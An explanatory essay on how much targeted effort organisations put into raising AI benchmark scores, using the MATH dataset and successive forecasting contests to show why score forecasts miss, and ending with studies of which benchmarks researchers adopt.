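# How much effort organisations put into raising scores on an AI benchmark, and what draws their attention

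## Benchmarks, MATH and the question of effort

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be photographs to label, programs to repair or exam questions to answer. Benchmark scores are among the most common evidence for how fast AI is improving, and people who forecast AI progress often do so by forecasting scores.

A benchmark score can rise because models have become better at almost everything, or because somebody has put work into that benchmark in particular. It is impossible to tell from the score alone which of these happened. It is also hard to predict a score without some idea of how much work organisations will put into the benchmark, which depends on what they want from it and what else they could be doing.

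### What a benchmark consists of

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric (a way of summarising performance as one number) that a research community has adopted to compare its methods. By this definition, a set of questions that only its makers use is not a benchmark, however good the questions are.

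Every benchmark has a test set, the questions that count towards the score. Some also have a training set, which developers may use however they like to prepare a system. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score, and the best reported score is the state of the art. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the method as one simple trick: split the data in two, allow anything on the training part, rank models on the test part, and let developers compete.

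Benchmarking began outside AI. According to Raji and colleagues, buyers in the 1960s ran benchmark programs on several computers to decide which one to purchase. The version that AI researchers inherited dates from the mid-1980s, when Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency, promoted a system for speech recognition and machine translation research with public training data, enrolled competitors and a referee who did the scoring. Researchers who had been getting new results twice a year could now test an idea every hour. Today, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new machine learning method gains acceptance largely by beating the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. Researchers therefore have a continuing reason to try to raise benchmark scores, but which benchmarks they will choose is an open question.

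### The MATH dataset

MATH is a good example of this because almost everyone expected its scores to rise slowly, and they rose fast. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the dataset in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). It contains 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty, and each has a worked solution.

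In one MATH problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different groups of two he can choose. He can choose two yellows, which gives one group, or two different colours out of four, which gives six, so the answer is 7. The arithmetic is trivial, and the difficulty is in seeing that the problem splits into those two cases. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test that sort of skill, which they contrast with plugging numbers into a known formula.

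A program grades the answers automatically. The model puts its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, and the program compares it with the reference answer. Differences of form are accepted, such as 0.5 for 1/2 or a missing unit. The program does not check the working, which makes the test cheap to run but allows a model to score with faulty reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues print one solution by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that reaches the right answer through steps that do not follow from each other.

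Even comparing two answers involves choices. In *MATH Level 5*, the research group Epoch AI ran models on the 1,324 hardest test problems and used three graders. The first matched strings of characters after some tidying, the second used an algebra program that treats 5/2 and 2.5 as the same number, and the third was a language model that judged whether the answers agreed. Epoch AI generally plots the third grader's scores.

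In 2021 the language models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The team also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Larger models scored only slightly better than smaller ones. Extending the trend, the team estimated that a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 40%. GPT-3, the largest they tested, had 175 billion, which is less than 10<sup>12</sup>. The team concluded that MATH would need new algorithms as well as more scale. Jack Clark called the benchmark "unbeatable" in the headline of his newsletter *Import AI 240* and was pleased that the field was "a long, long way from solving it."

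Scores on MATH approached the maximum about three and a half years after the benchmark's release. By June 2022 the state of the art was 50.3%, far outside the range that commissioned forecasters had given. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported a score of 94.8% for the company's new model o1 and said that MATH no longer differentiated the best models. Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), closed on 1 January 2025 with the same figure as its answer.

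### Saturation, stagnation and contamination

MATH is now saturated, meaning the top systems score so near the ceiling that their scores no longer separate them. In *MATH 500*, the independent tester Vals AI ran models on a sample of 500 MATH problems until it retired the test for this reason. Its final ranking, from January 2026, has Google's Gemini 3 Pro first with 96.4%, then Grok 4 with 96.2% and GPT-5 with 96.0%, gaps of one question each. The way a tester runs the exam affects scores by more than these gaps. Vals AI measured o1 at 90.4%, more than four points below OpenAI's own figure, which OpenAI obtained with the model's thinking time set to the maximum.

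*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are so close that chance could explain the differences, and are also near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. The definition does not include human performance. Models can pass the human level and still differ from one another by a margin worth measuring, as they did on MATH for a while after passing the gold medallist's 90%.

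Saturation isn't bad in itself. If a benchmark's questions test the intended skill, saturation means that AI systems have that skill. People don't regret the saturation of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, current methods reach about 99.87%.

Stagnation is a halt in progress below the highest attainable score. Akhtar and colleagues use the word when the top models' scores cluster well below that ceiling, and they attribute it to limits of the models, noise in the measurement, or faults in the benchmark. Another possible explanation is that nobody is trying to raise the score. A state of the art stuck at 30% looks the same on a chart whether ten laboratories have tried to improve on it and failed or none has tried. If ten have failed, the score will probably stay there until someone has a new idea, but if none has tried, it could jump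 within months of somebody taking an interest.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train language models on huge scrapes of the web, which contains the questions and their answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for it by giving models only the first 60% of the text of each problem in a 500-problem subset of MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. The figures for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 of about the same size were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published after Qwen's training, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

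That is strong evidence of memorisation, and the contaminated test had also made a worthless training method look useful. Other groups had reported that further training raised Qwen's MATH score even when answers were rewarded at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH, but when they repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement.

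### What an organisation can pay for

Here, "improving a benchmark" means raising the score on a test, rather than making the test itself better. Making and repairing tests is a separate activity, often with its own budget, and it can be substantial. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced an update to FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. The update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the set. A repair on that scale can change every model's score even if the models stay the same. Somebody also has to keep a test available. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* now opens with a notice that the site has disabled access to this copy after a copyright complaint.

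Money that raises benchmark scores can be spent on improving models in general. A company trains a larger model on more text, with improved methods, because it wants a better product. This general progress raises the MATH score along with dozens of others, and would do so even if no one at the company had heard of MATH. Targeted effort is work, data, computing power or money devoted to raising the score on one benchmark or improving the narrow skill it tests. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) similarly divides the sources of progress on MATH into the general scaling of language models and specific efforts on mathematical reasoning.

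Hendrycks and colleagues, who created MATH, were also the first to try to raise scores on it. With the benchmark they released AMPS, a 23-gigabyte collection of practice material containing over 100,000 exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million that they generated with 100 purpose-written scripts. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters on AMPS and then on MATH's own training problems, and it scored 5.4%. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, trained on MATH's training problems but not on AMPS, scored 5.2%. So the practice material helped about as much as making the model 130 times bigger. That ratio is uncertain, because both models failed almost every question and their scores differed by only ten problems in 5,000. Still, the result shows that well-chosen data can substitute for a lot of general scale, and that a small team can supply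 it.

A model that has worked through five million exercises may really be better at mathematics, so it would be wrong to call this targeted effort cheating. Other ways of raising a score improve ability less, and by differing amounts. A laboratory can drill a model on problems in the style of one competition, tune how it lays out its final answer or, in the extreme case, let it memorise the test questions. The Max Planck Institute's essay compares the situation to choosing between a worse student who crammed for an exam and a better student who did not. It proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before the test, which makes comparisons between models fairer but does not help predict how much cramming there will be next year.

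### Why a forecast has to include effort

Suppose a laboratory's current model scores 70% on a benchmark, and its next general model, due in three months, will score about 76% without any work aimed at that benchmark. If a team of five spent a month collecting practice problems and checking where the model goes wrong, the score would be 80% instead. The laboratory has to decide whether the extra four points are worth a month of the team's time.

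Suppose a month of work would raise a model's MATH score by four points. Whether a laboratory does that work depends on things unrelated to the model's capability. If the best rival scores 78%, the gain would put the model in first place and earn a line in the launch announcement, but no one would notice it if the rival scores 90%. The team may also have more useful work to do if its customers mostly want help with programming. Two laboratories with identical models could therefore sensibly make different choices and publish scores four points apart.

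A forecaster might know all of this except whether the laboratory will go ahead. If the probability that it will is *p*, the expected score is 76 + 4*p* per cent. With *p* at 30%, the expected score is 77.2%, but the laboratory will almost certainly not get that score, because the real result will be close to either 76% or 80%. To reduce this uncertainty, the forecaster would need to know something about the laboratory's priorities, since knowing more about the model would not help.

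The effect is larger for the state of the art because it is the highest score anyone has achieved, so a single laboratory can raise it. Suppose ten laboratories could each make the push, and each has a 20% chance of deciding to. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. With only two such laboratories it is 36%. A forecaster who correctly reasons that a typical laboratory probably has other priorities will still underestimate the benchmark's progress if they ignore how many laboratories could make the push. Real laboratories don't decide independently. They watch each other's announcements, and one good result may draw others in or persuade them that there is little left to gain.

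## How forecasters estimated the effort that MATH would receive

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had helped create MATH, paid forecasters to predict AI scores on it. The contest covered four benchmarks and ran on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money by giving accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the state of the art on each benchmark for 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years. With 60 to 70 people taking part, the prizes averaged about $80 per person per benchmark, or $20 per prediction.

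Besides MATH, the contest included three other benchmarks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short videos. An adversarial version of CIFAR-10 tests whether a system can sort small photographs into ten classes after an attacker has slightly altered the pixels to mislead it.

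| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges they had thought 90% likely to contain the results. Yet their MATH forecasts of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025 had seemed bold at the time, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected a model to pass 50% so soon. The actual score in 2022 was within two points of the forecast for 2025.

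Many researchers probably expected even less effort. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do, and Steinhardt had been somewhat worried about this too. Anyone who thought MATH was that far out of reach would also have expected it to get little effort, since few people spend months on a benchmark when they see no hope of progress.

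Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that models would score above 50.3% by 2026, and a model reached that score in 2022. Poor pay might explain the other bad forecasts, and so might Hypermind's software, which limited the shape of the distributions that people could enter, but Samotsvety could enter any distribution it liked.

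### Did MATH simply get more effort?

Steinhardt worried that the results suggested AI capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties, such as resistance to attack, advanced slowly. One reason may be that people worked harder on capabilities. Companies were investing heavily in language models in 2021 and 2022, and better language models tend to score higher on MATH and MMLU. An image classifier that withstands doctored pixels probably had much less commercial appeal.

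The video benchmark, Something Something v2, doesn't fit this explanation well, because it measures a capability but its score was only 2.3 points above the forecast. Both large misses were on language benchmarks, while both benchmarks that used pictures or video came out close to their forecasts. So the forecasters may simply have underestimated language models in general, which could have happened even if nobody had made any special effort on MATH or MMLU.

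There are other possible explanations. Robustness to attack may be a harder technical problem, on which the same amount of work achieves less. MATH was also new, and researchers had tried only a few models on it, so easy improvements probably remained. The best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had similarly risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. The shortfall on adversarial CIFAR-10 was also only 3.8 points, which was near the edge of the forecasters' 90% credible interval but still inside it, so it needs less explanation than the misses on MATH and MMLU.

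Effort is a better explanation for the difference between the two language benchmarks. The top score on MMLU beat its forecast by about 10 points, and the top score on MATH beat its forecast by about 38. The MATH record came from Minerva, which Google researchers made by further training PaLM, the company's general language model, on mathematical and scientific text. The MMLU record came from Chinchilla, a general model by DeepMind with no comparable specialisation. This compares only two benchmarks. A proper test would need figures for the staff and computing power behind every attempt on each benchmark, which the contest did not collect.

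### Counting papers

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecast for the following June, after an hour's discussion with his research group. One consideration they listed was how much people would work on improving MATH performance, which he tried to estimate by counting papers.

For general progress, he listed the six language-model papers since the start of 2019 that had achieved broad state-of-the-art results: GPT-2, GPT-3, UnifiedQA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. That is about 1.7 a year over three and a half years. Targeted work was harder to count, because there were many papers on mathematics but few were large enough to have a chance of beating the record. He guessed a rate of 1.1 a year.

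He then used a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of events when events occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is *λ* per year, the probability of exactly *k* papers in a year is *λ*<sup>*k*</sup>*e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>/*k*!. For no papers at all, this reduces to *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>. Steinhardt's rates give these probabilities:

| Papers in the next year | Leading language models (1.7 a year) | Large mathematics projects (1.1 a year) |
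|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 33% |
| One | 31% | 37% |
| Two | 26% | 20% |
| More than two | 25% | 10% |

If the two kinds of paper are independent, the chance of getting neither is 0.18 × 0.33, or about 6%. Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress at 12%, about twice that, for two reasons. First, the two kinds of paper were probably correlated. For instance, in a year when companies publish few large language models, mathematics teams have fewer new models to build on. Second, a new language model might not help, because its developers might not test it on MATH, or might leave out some of Minerva's methods and fail to beat 50.3%.

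He combined these considerations by judgement, but his 12% can be checked. Correlation alone could raise the 6% to at most 18%, because a year without either kind of paper can't be more likely than a year without language-model papers. If there is no correlation, but only 60% of the leading language models get tested on MATH and beat the record, then the rate of papers that matter is 0.6 × 1.7 + 1.1 = 2.12 a year, and the chance of getting none is *e*<sup>−2.12</sup>, which is 12%. So either consideration could justify his number without extreme assumptions.

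The assumption of a constant rate is more doubtful. Half of the six papers came out between December 2021 and April 2022, after a gap of 19 months with none. If Steinhardt had counted only the previous twelve months, he would have got a rate of three a year and a 5% chance of a year with no papers. If he had done the same a year earlier, he would have found no papers. With so few papers, the estimate depends heavily on which period the forecaster chooses.

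Steinhardt took "no significant progress" to mean a gain of at most five points, which would leave the record at or below about 55%. If Google or another large organisation decided to work on MATH, he estimated a median gain of 21 points from the improvements that seemed available, bringing the score to about 71%. Extrapolating from past trends gave him the same figure. The record had risen by nearly three points a month since MATH came out, and another year at that pace would have taken it to 85%. But scores on other benchmarks had often jumped at first and then slowed down, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace.

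Finally, Steinhardt moved his forecast slightly towards the Metaculus forecast for *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which attracted 60 forecasters over three years. The Metaculus median for June 2023 was 74% at the time. Steinhardt's final median was 73%, and he put a 10% chance on a score below 55%, which roughly covers the possibility that nobody makes a serious improvement.

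### Why MMLU was different

Steinhardt thought there was nothing "special" about MMLU compared with other language benchmarks. He therefore expected most of its gains to come from better language models in general, with a little help from work on quantitative reasoning. He put the chance of a year without a new leading language model at 18%, and in that case expected MMLU to stay below about 74%. At least some progress was more likely on MATH, because a mathematics team could raise its score even without new general models.

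The contest rules also allowed more targeted effort on MATH than on MMLU, whichever benchmark researchers might have preferred to work on. Developers could train a model for MATH however they liked as long as they did not use the test set, but they could not train specifically on MMLU's data.

Even general progress depended on someone deciding to pursue it. Chinchilla held the MMLU record with 67.5%, but Minerva was much better on the science and mathematics exams. Steinhardt calculated that a model with the strengths of both would score 74.2%. The methods for building one were already known, but Chinchilla belonged to DeepMind and Minerva to Google, then separate research organisations, and at least one of them would have to train a new model. He thought there was a 65% chance that this would happen within a year.

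### What happened in 2023

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared his forecasts with the results. The record on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The record on MMLU was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. He had been slightly too optimistic about MATH and somewhat too pessimistic about MMLU, but neither result was very surprising.

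He had also been right about where the progress would come from. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the MMLU record, answering after seeing five example questions and with no special training for the test. The MATH record came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper in which an OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4, training it further on mathematical material.

In his review, Steinhardt noted that this record had required OpenAI to produce GPT-4 and someone to fine-tune it on mathematics. He did not think it was obvious, even in hindsight, that both would happen.

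This matters for the Poisson calculation, which assumed that either a general model or a mathematics project could raise the score on its own. If a new record requires both in the same year, the probability of a record is 0.82 × 0.67, or about 55%, assuming independence. The chance of no progress is then 45% instead of 6%. Neither extreme is realistic, since a team could also have improved an older model such as Minerva. But the same rates give very different answers under the two assumptions, and Steinhardt's method provides no way to choose between them.

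He found other mistakes in his review. He had forgotten that new models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. He had also assumed that each system would keep the advantages of the last one, but the OpenAI team fine-tuned on 1.5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. He warned that an obvious improvement can be public knowledge for a while before anyone uses it to raise the record. On MMLU, several techniques would probably have improved GPT-4's score, but nobody had formally published a result with them.

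The record also depended on which results the contest accepted. *Let's Verify Step by Step* included a better way of choosing among a model's answers, which added about ten points on MATH. The contest excluded that result because the team had used training data that the rules did not allow. If it had counted, the score would have been around 80%, above Steinhardt's median instead of below it. Soon after the deadline, another group reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Commenters under Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether that should count, since the human competitions behind MATH do not allow calculators. A forecaster therefore has to predict both what kinds of effort people will make and which kinds the judge will accept.

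### Why the errors are so large

Google published the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts resolved. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. Until then the record was about 7%. If the contest had ended one day earlier, the forecasters' 12.7% would have been too high, and people might now cite the contest as an example of excessive optimism about AI.

Because a single well-funded team can set a new record, the top score can stay unchanged for a year and then rise by 43 points in a day. Even a forecaster who correctly predicts the average speed of progress will often be far off about the score on any particular date.

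A sensible forecast for this kind of benchmark should often have two peaks, one near the current score and one near what a serious attempt would achieve. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 had given an 87% chance that the score on MATH would stay at 7% and a 13% chance that someone would raise it to 50%. That forecast averages 12.6%, almost the same as the Hypermind figure. But Minerva's score would have surprised this forecaster much less than it surprised the actual forecasters, who gave scores around 50% hardly any probability.

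Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later said he would have put more weight on high scores if Hypermind's software had let him combine several distributions, as Metaculus does. But he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile, so the software was only part of the problem. He had also thought that a jump of this size was very unlikely.

One team's work can also cause forecasting errors on several benchmarks at once. The 2023 records on MATH and MMLU both used GPT-4, so anyone who misjudged when OpenAI would release it was likely to be wrong about both benchmarks. Two such errors are weaker evidence about a forecaster's judgement than two unrelated ones.

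Some people already know what the laboratories are doing. One commenter on Steinhardt's review took part in two of the forecasting contests but skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Outsiders had to estimate how likely such a result was, while a few insiders had already seen it and only had to predict whether the company would publish it.

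### Who predicted best

Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts with the 2023 results and ranked the Metaculus crowd first, slightly ahead of himself. Hypermind's forecasters came last, even though they had a month longer and could read his published forecast. Their range for MATH included the actual result, but the MMLU result of 86.4% was far outside their final distribution. In July their median for MMLU had been only 72.5%, which Steinhardt pointed out at the time was below what a combination of Chinchilla and Minerva would already achieve.

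He placed participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, between these groups. The 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent track records. They predicted MATH scores for 2024. In the first round, the superforecasters saw only a 5% chance of a score above 55% within two years. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time this round's forecasts were due, and some superforecasters had probably not heard about that result. By the final round, the AI experts' median forecast had reached 80%.

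The 2024 results were higher than the XPT participants had expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that the experts had given the MATH outcome a probability of 21.4% and the superforecasters 9.3%. For MMLU, the probabilities were 25% and 7.2%. Both groups were also surprised when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had assigned 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

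Across the 38 XPT questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that extended past trends. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events or slowly changing quantities, on which such a program does well. MATH in 2021 was different. It had only a handful of scores below 7% and no upward trend to extend, so the program would have missed Minerva too.

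Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The analysis dates from just before the first contest on MATH, so a forecaster who corrected for past mistakes might have lowered their estimate.

### Forecasts for 2025

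By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several benchmarks rise unexpectedly fast. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later published an analysis of the results:

| Benchmark | Best score given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
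|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

A score of 0 on RE-Bench matches the performance of the code the model is given, and a score of 1 matches that of an expert's solution, so the scores are not percentages.

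These forecasts were much better than the ones for MATH in 2021. Some respondents also gave 80% credible intervals, and 70% to 87% of those intervals contained the true result, depending on the benchmark. The median forecast was too high on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, but AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) reports that two of the project's staff overestimated progress on RE-Bench, the benchmark on which they did worst.

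Forecasters had good reasons to expect a lot of effort on SWE-bench Verified. Some pointed out that many laboratories optimise their models for this benchmark and that raising its score is part of some people's jobs. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the score didn't get closer to 90%. Faulty questions are an unlikely explanation, since other analyses suggest that only 5 to 10% of them have errors. The models that Epoch AI tested had together solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved all of these. So a forecaster can be right that a benchmark will get a lot of attention and still overestimate how much its score will rise.

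On Cybench, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that is good at security competitions may look dangerous and attract scrutiny. The forecasters gave this reluctance too much weight, which Epoch AI suspects is one reason the median forecast was 20 points too low.

But I don't want to attribute everything to effort.

 

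Misleading starting points probably contributed to both errors. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and some forecasters had started from the 72% that OpenAI had just reported for its new model o3. Binksmith and colleagues did not accept that figure because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, and the highest score they accepted was 62%. The forecast for Cybench was too low, and Binksmith and colleagues had told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for another OpenAI model, o1.

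Forecasters disagreed about OSWorld partly because they differed on what effort could achieve. According to Epoch AI, the more optimistic forecasters saw the remaining obstacles as engineering problems that researchers could solve if they spent enough time on them. The more cautious ones thought the tasks required an ability to work with images that language models lacked. The result was above the median forecast, which favours the optimists, although many of the tasks turned out not to need the graphical interface.

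The FrontierMath forecasts show again how much one announcement can matter. While the survey was still open, OpenAI reported a score of about 24% for o3, which was already higher than the median earlier forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts, and their median ended up about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, but it combined early forecasts that were much too low with later ones that were somewhat too high.

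### How the 2026 forecasts are doing

The 2026 edition of the survey closed on 25 January, but its questions cover scores up to 31 December, so the final results are not yet known. One question is about Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of the benchmark. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?* is a prediction market on the same question. In the spring, when the best score was 42%, traders estimated a 57% chance that the best score at the end of the year would be between 60% and 80%.

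Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath in June, which has complicated forecasting questions about the benchmark. The Manifold market will use the new version if its difficulty is comparable. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of a similar question, *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September 2026?*, possibly because of the repair. Forecasters who had thought carefully about how hard laboratories would work on Tier 4 therefore got no score for that part.

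Other forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, predicted how well the best model would do on software tasks by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, up from about five hours when the forecast was made (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*). Cotra writes in *Hurtling through 2026* that this already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

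Todd (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. They have an obvious interest in making their products sound impressive, but they also know what their own staff are working on, which everyone else has to guess.

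Some recent forecasts were too high. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, made quantitative predictions about that year, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario's forecasters had expected rapid progress from the start, so the general tendency to underestimate AI does not mean that a higher forecast is always better.

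## Which benchmarks researchers take up and which they ignore

Someone guessing in 2021 how much work MATH would attract could have started with the share of new benchmarks that attract much work at all. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only 51% of them had results from three or more different dates.

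The data came from Papers With Code, a public site that collected machine learning papers, datasets and scores. Anyone could add a published result.

Researchers also used some datasets far more than others. To compare datasets of the same age, Ott and colleagues took those whose first results dated from 2018 and counted the papers that reported results on each. The top 22% of language datasets accounted for as many papers as the other 78%, so a dataset in the top group had, on average, about three and a half times as many papers as one below it. For vision, the figure was 21%. Across datasets of all ages, the top 10% in language and the top 5% in vision accounted for as many papers as all the rest.

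Some of these benchmarks were less neglected than they look, because Papers With Code missed many results. Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read 365 of the citing papers, and 14 of those had set a new record. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 291 record-setting papers. Papers With Code had 95, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, sampling error alone means the true coverage could be anywhere from a fifth to a half. If volunteers recorded results more carefully for famous benchmarks than for obscure ones, which seems likely, real use was somewhat more even than it appears on the site.

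Most of the citing papers reported no result on the dataset they cited, so a benchmark can be well known even if few people work on it.

### What the popular datasets had in common

Ott and colleagues then compared 20 popular datasets with 20 neglected ones. Each group was half vision and half language datasets, and all 40 had their first results in 2018.

| | Popular | Neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reporting results (median) | 14 | 2 |
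| Types of task (median) | 2 | 1 |
| Sub-benchmarks (median) | 2 | 1 |
| Dedicated leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
| First or last author at a leading company or university | 50% | 20% |
| Institutions among the authors (median) | 2 | 1 |

The difference in the number of institutions could easily be due to chance, and launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference. The other differences were statistically significant in the team's tests.

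I would trust the leaderboard result most.

Seven of the popular datasets had a leaderboard, and none of the neglected ones did. If seven leaderboards were assigned at random among the 40 datasets, the chance of all seven landing in the popular group would be about 0.4%. The result for leading institutions is weaker. It rests on ten popular datasets against four neglected ones, and the team used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would double the p-value from 0.024 to about 0.05, which is weak evidence when a team has tested several attributes at once.

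Even the well-supported differences don't show what causes popularity. The count of task types includes uses that the makers never planned, and a dataset that is already widely used is likely to gain more of these. A leaderboard may attract researchers, but makers who run one probably also write better instructions, which could explain the popularity instead. A leaderboard isn't essential, since 13 of the 20 popular datasets had none.

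The comparison also can't be used to estimate a new benchmark's chance of success, because the team chose equal numbers of datasets from the two extremes of popularity and left out everything in between. Although ten of the 14 datasets from leading institutions were popular, a new dataset from Berkeley does not necessarily have a 71% chance of success.

### Where the tests come from and who sets the records

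A larger study shows the advantage of well-known institutions more clearly. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traced 43,140 uses of datasets in 26,535 papers to the institutions that introduced the datasets. Twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. The study also relied on Papers With Code, so it shares the site's gaps and does not independently confirm the work of Ott and colleagues.

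Koch and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of times researchers use dataset *i*, and there are *n* datasets with an average of *x̄* uses, then

*G* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub>Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*j*</sub>| / (2*n*²*x̄*).

The team multiplied this by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct a bias in small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median research field had a coefficient of 0.60. A field with six datasets would get this value if one had ten uses and the others had one each. After adjusting for the size and age of fields, the team estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015.

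Creating a dataset for a task often doesn't get researchers to use it. In the typical field, most of the datasets in use were created in that field, yet 57.8% of dataset uses involved ones borrowed from another task. In image generation, only 7.5% of papers tested their systems on data collected for image generation.

Language research was a partial exception. Borrowed datasets made up only 27% of uses in the typical language field, compared with 72% in vision, and concentration rose more slowly. Koch and colleagues suggest that language datasets may be easier to make, or that language fields are larger and more coherent. Either way, a new language benchmark such as MATH had a better chance of finding users than a new vision benchmark.

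Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, analysed about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks, grouping the researchers and institutions into communities. Communities were more likely to improve the state of the art if they spanned several institutions, included both universities and companies, and kept working for a long time. According to Ott and colleagues' summary of the study, these were mostly American or Asian universities working with companies such as Google and Facebook.

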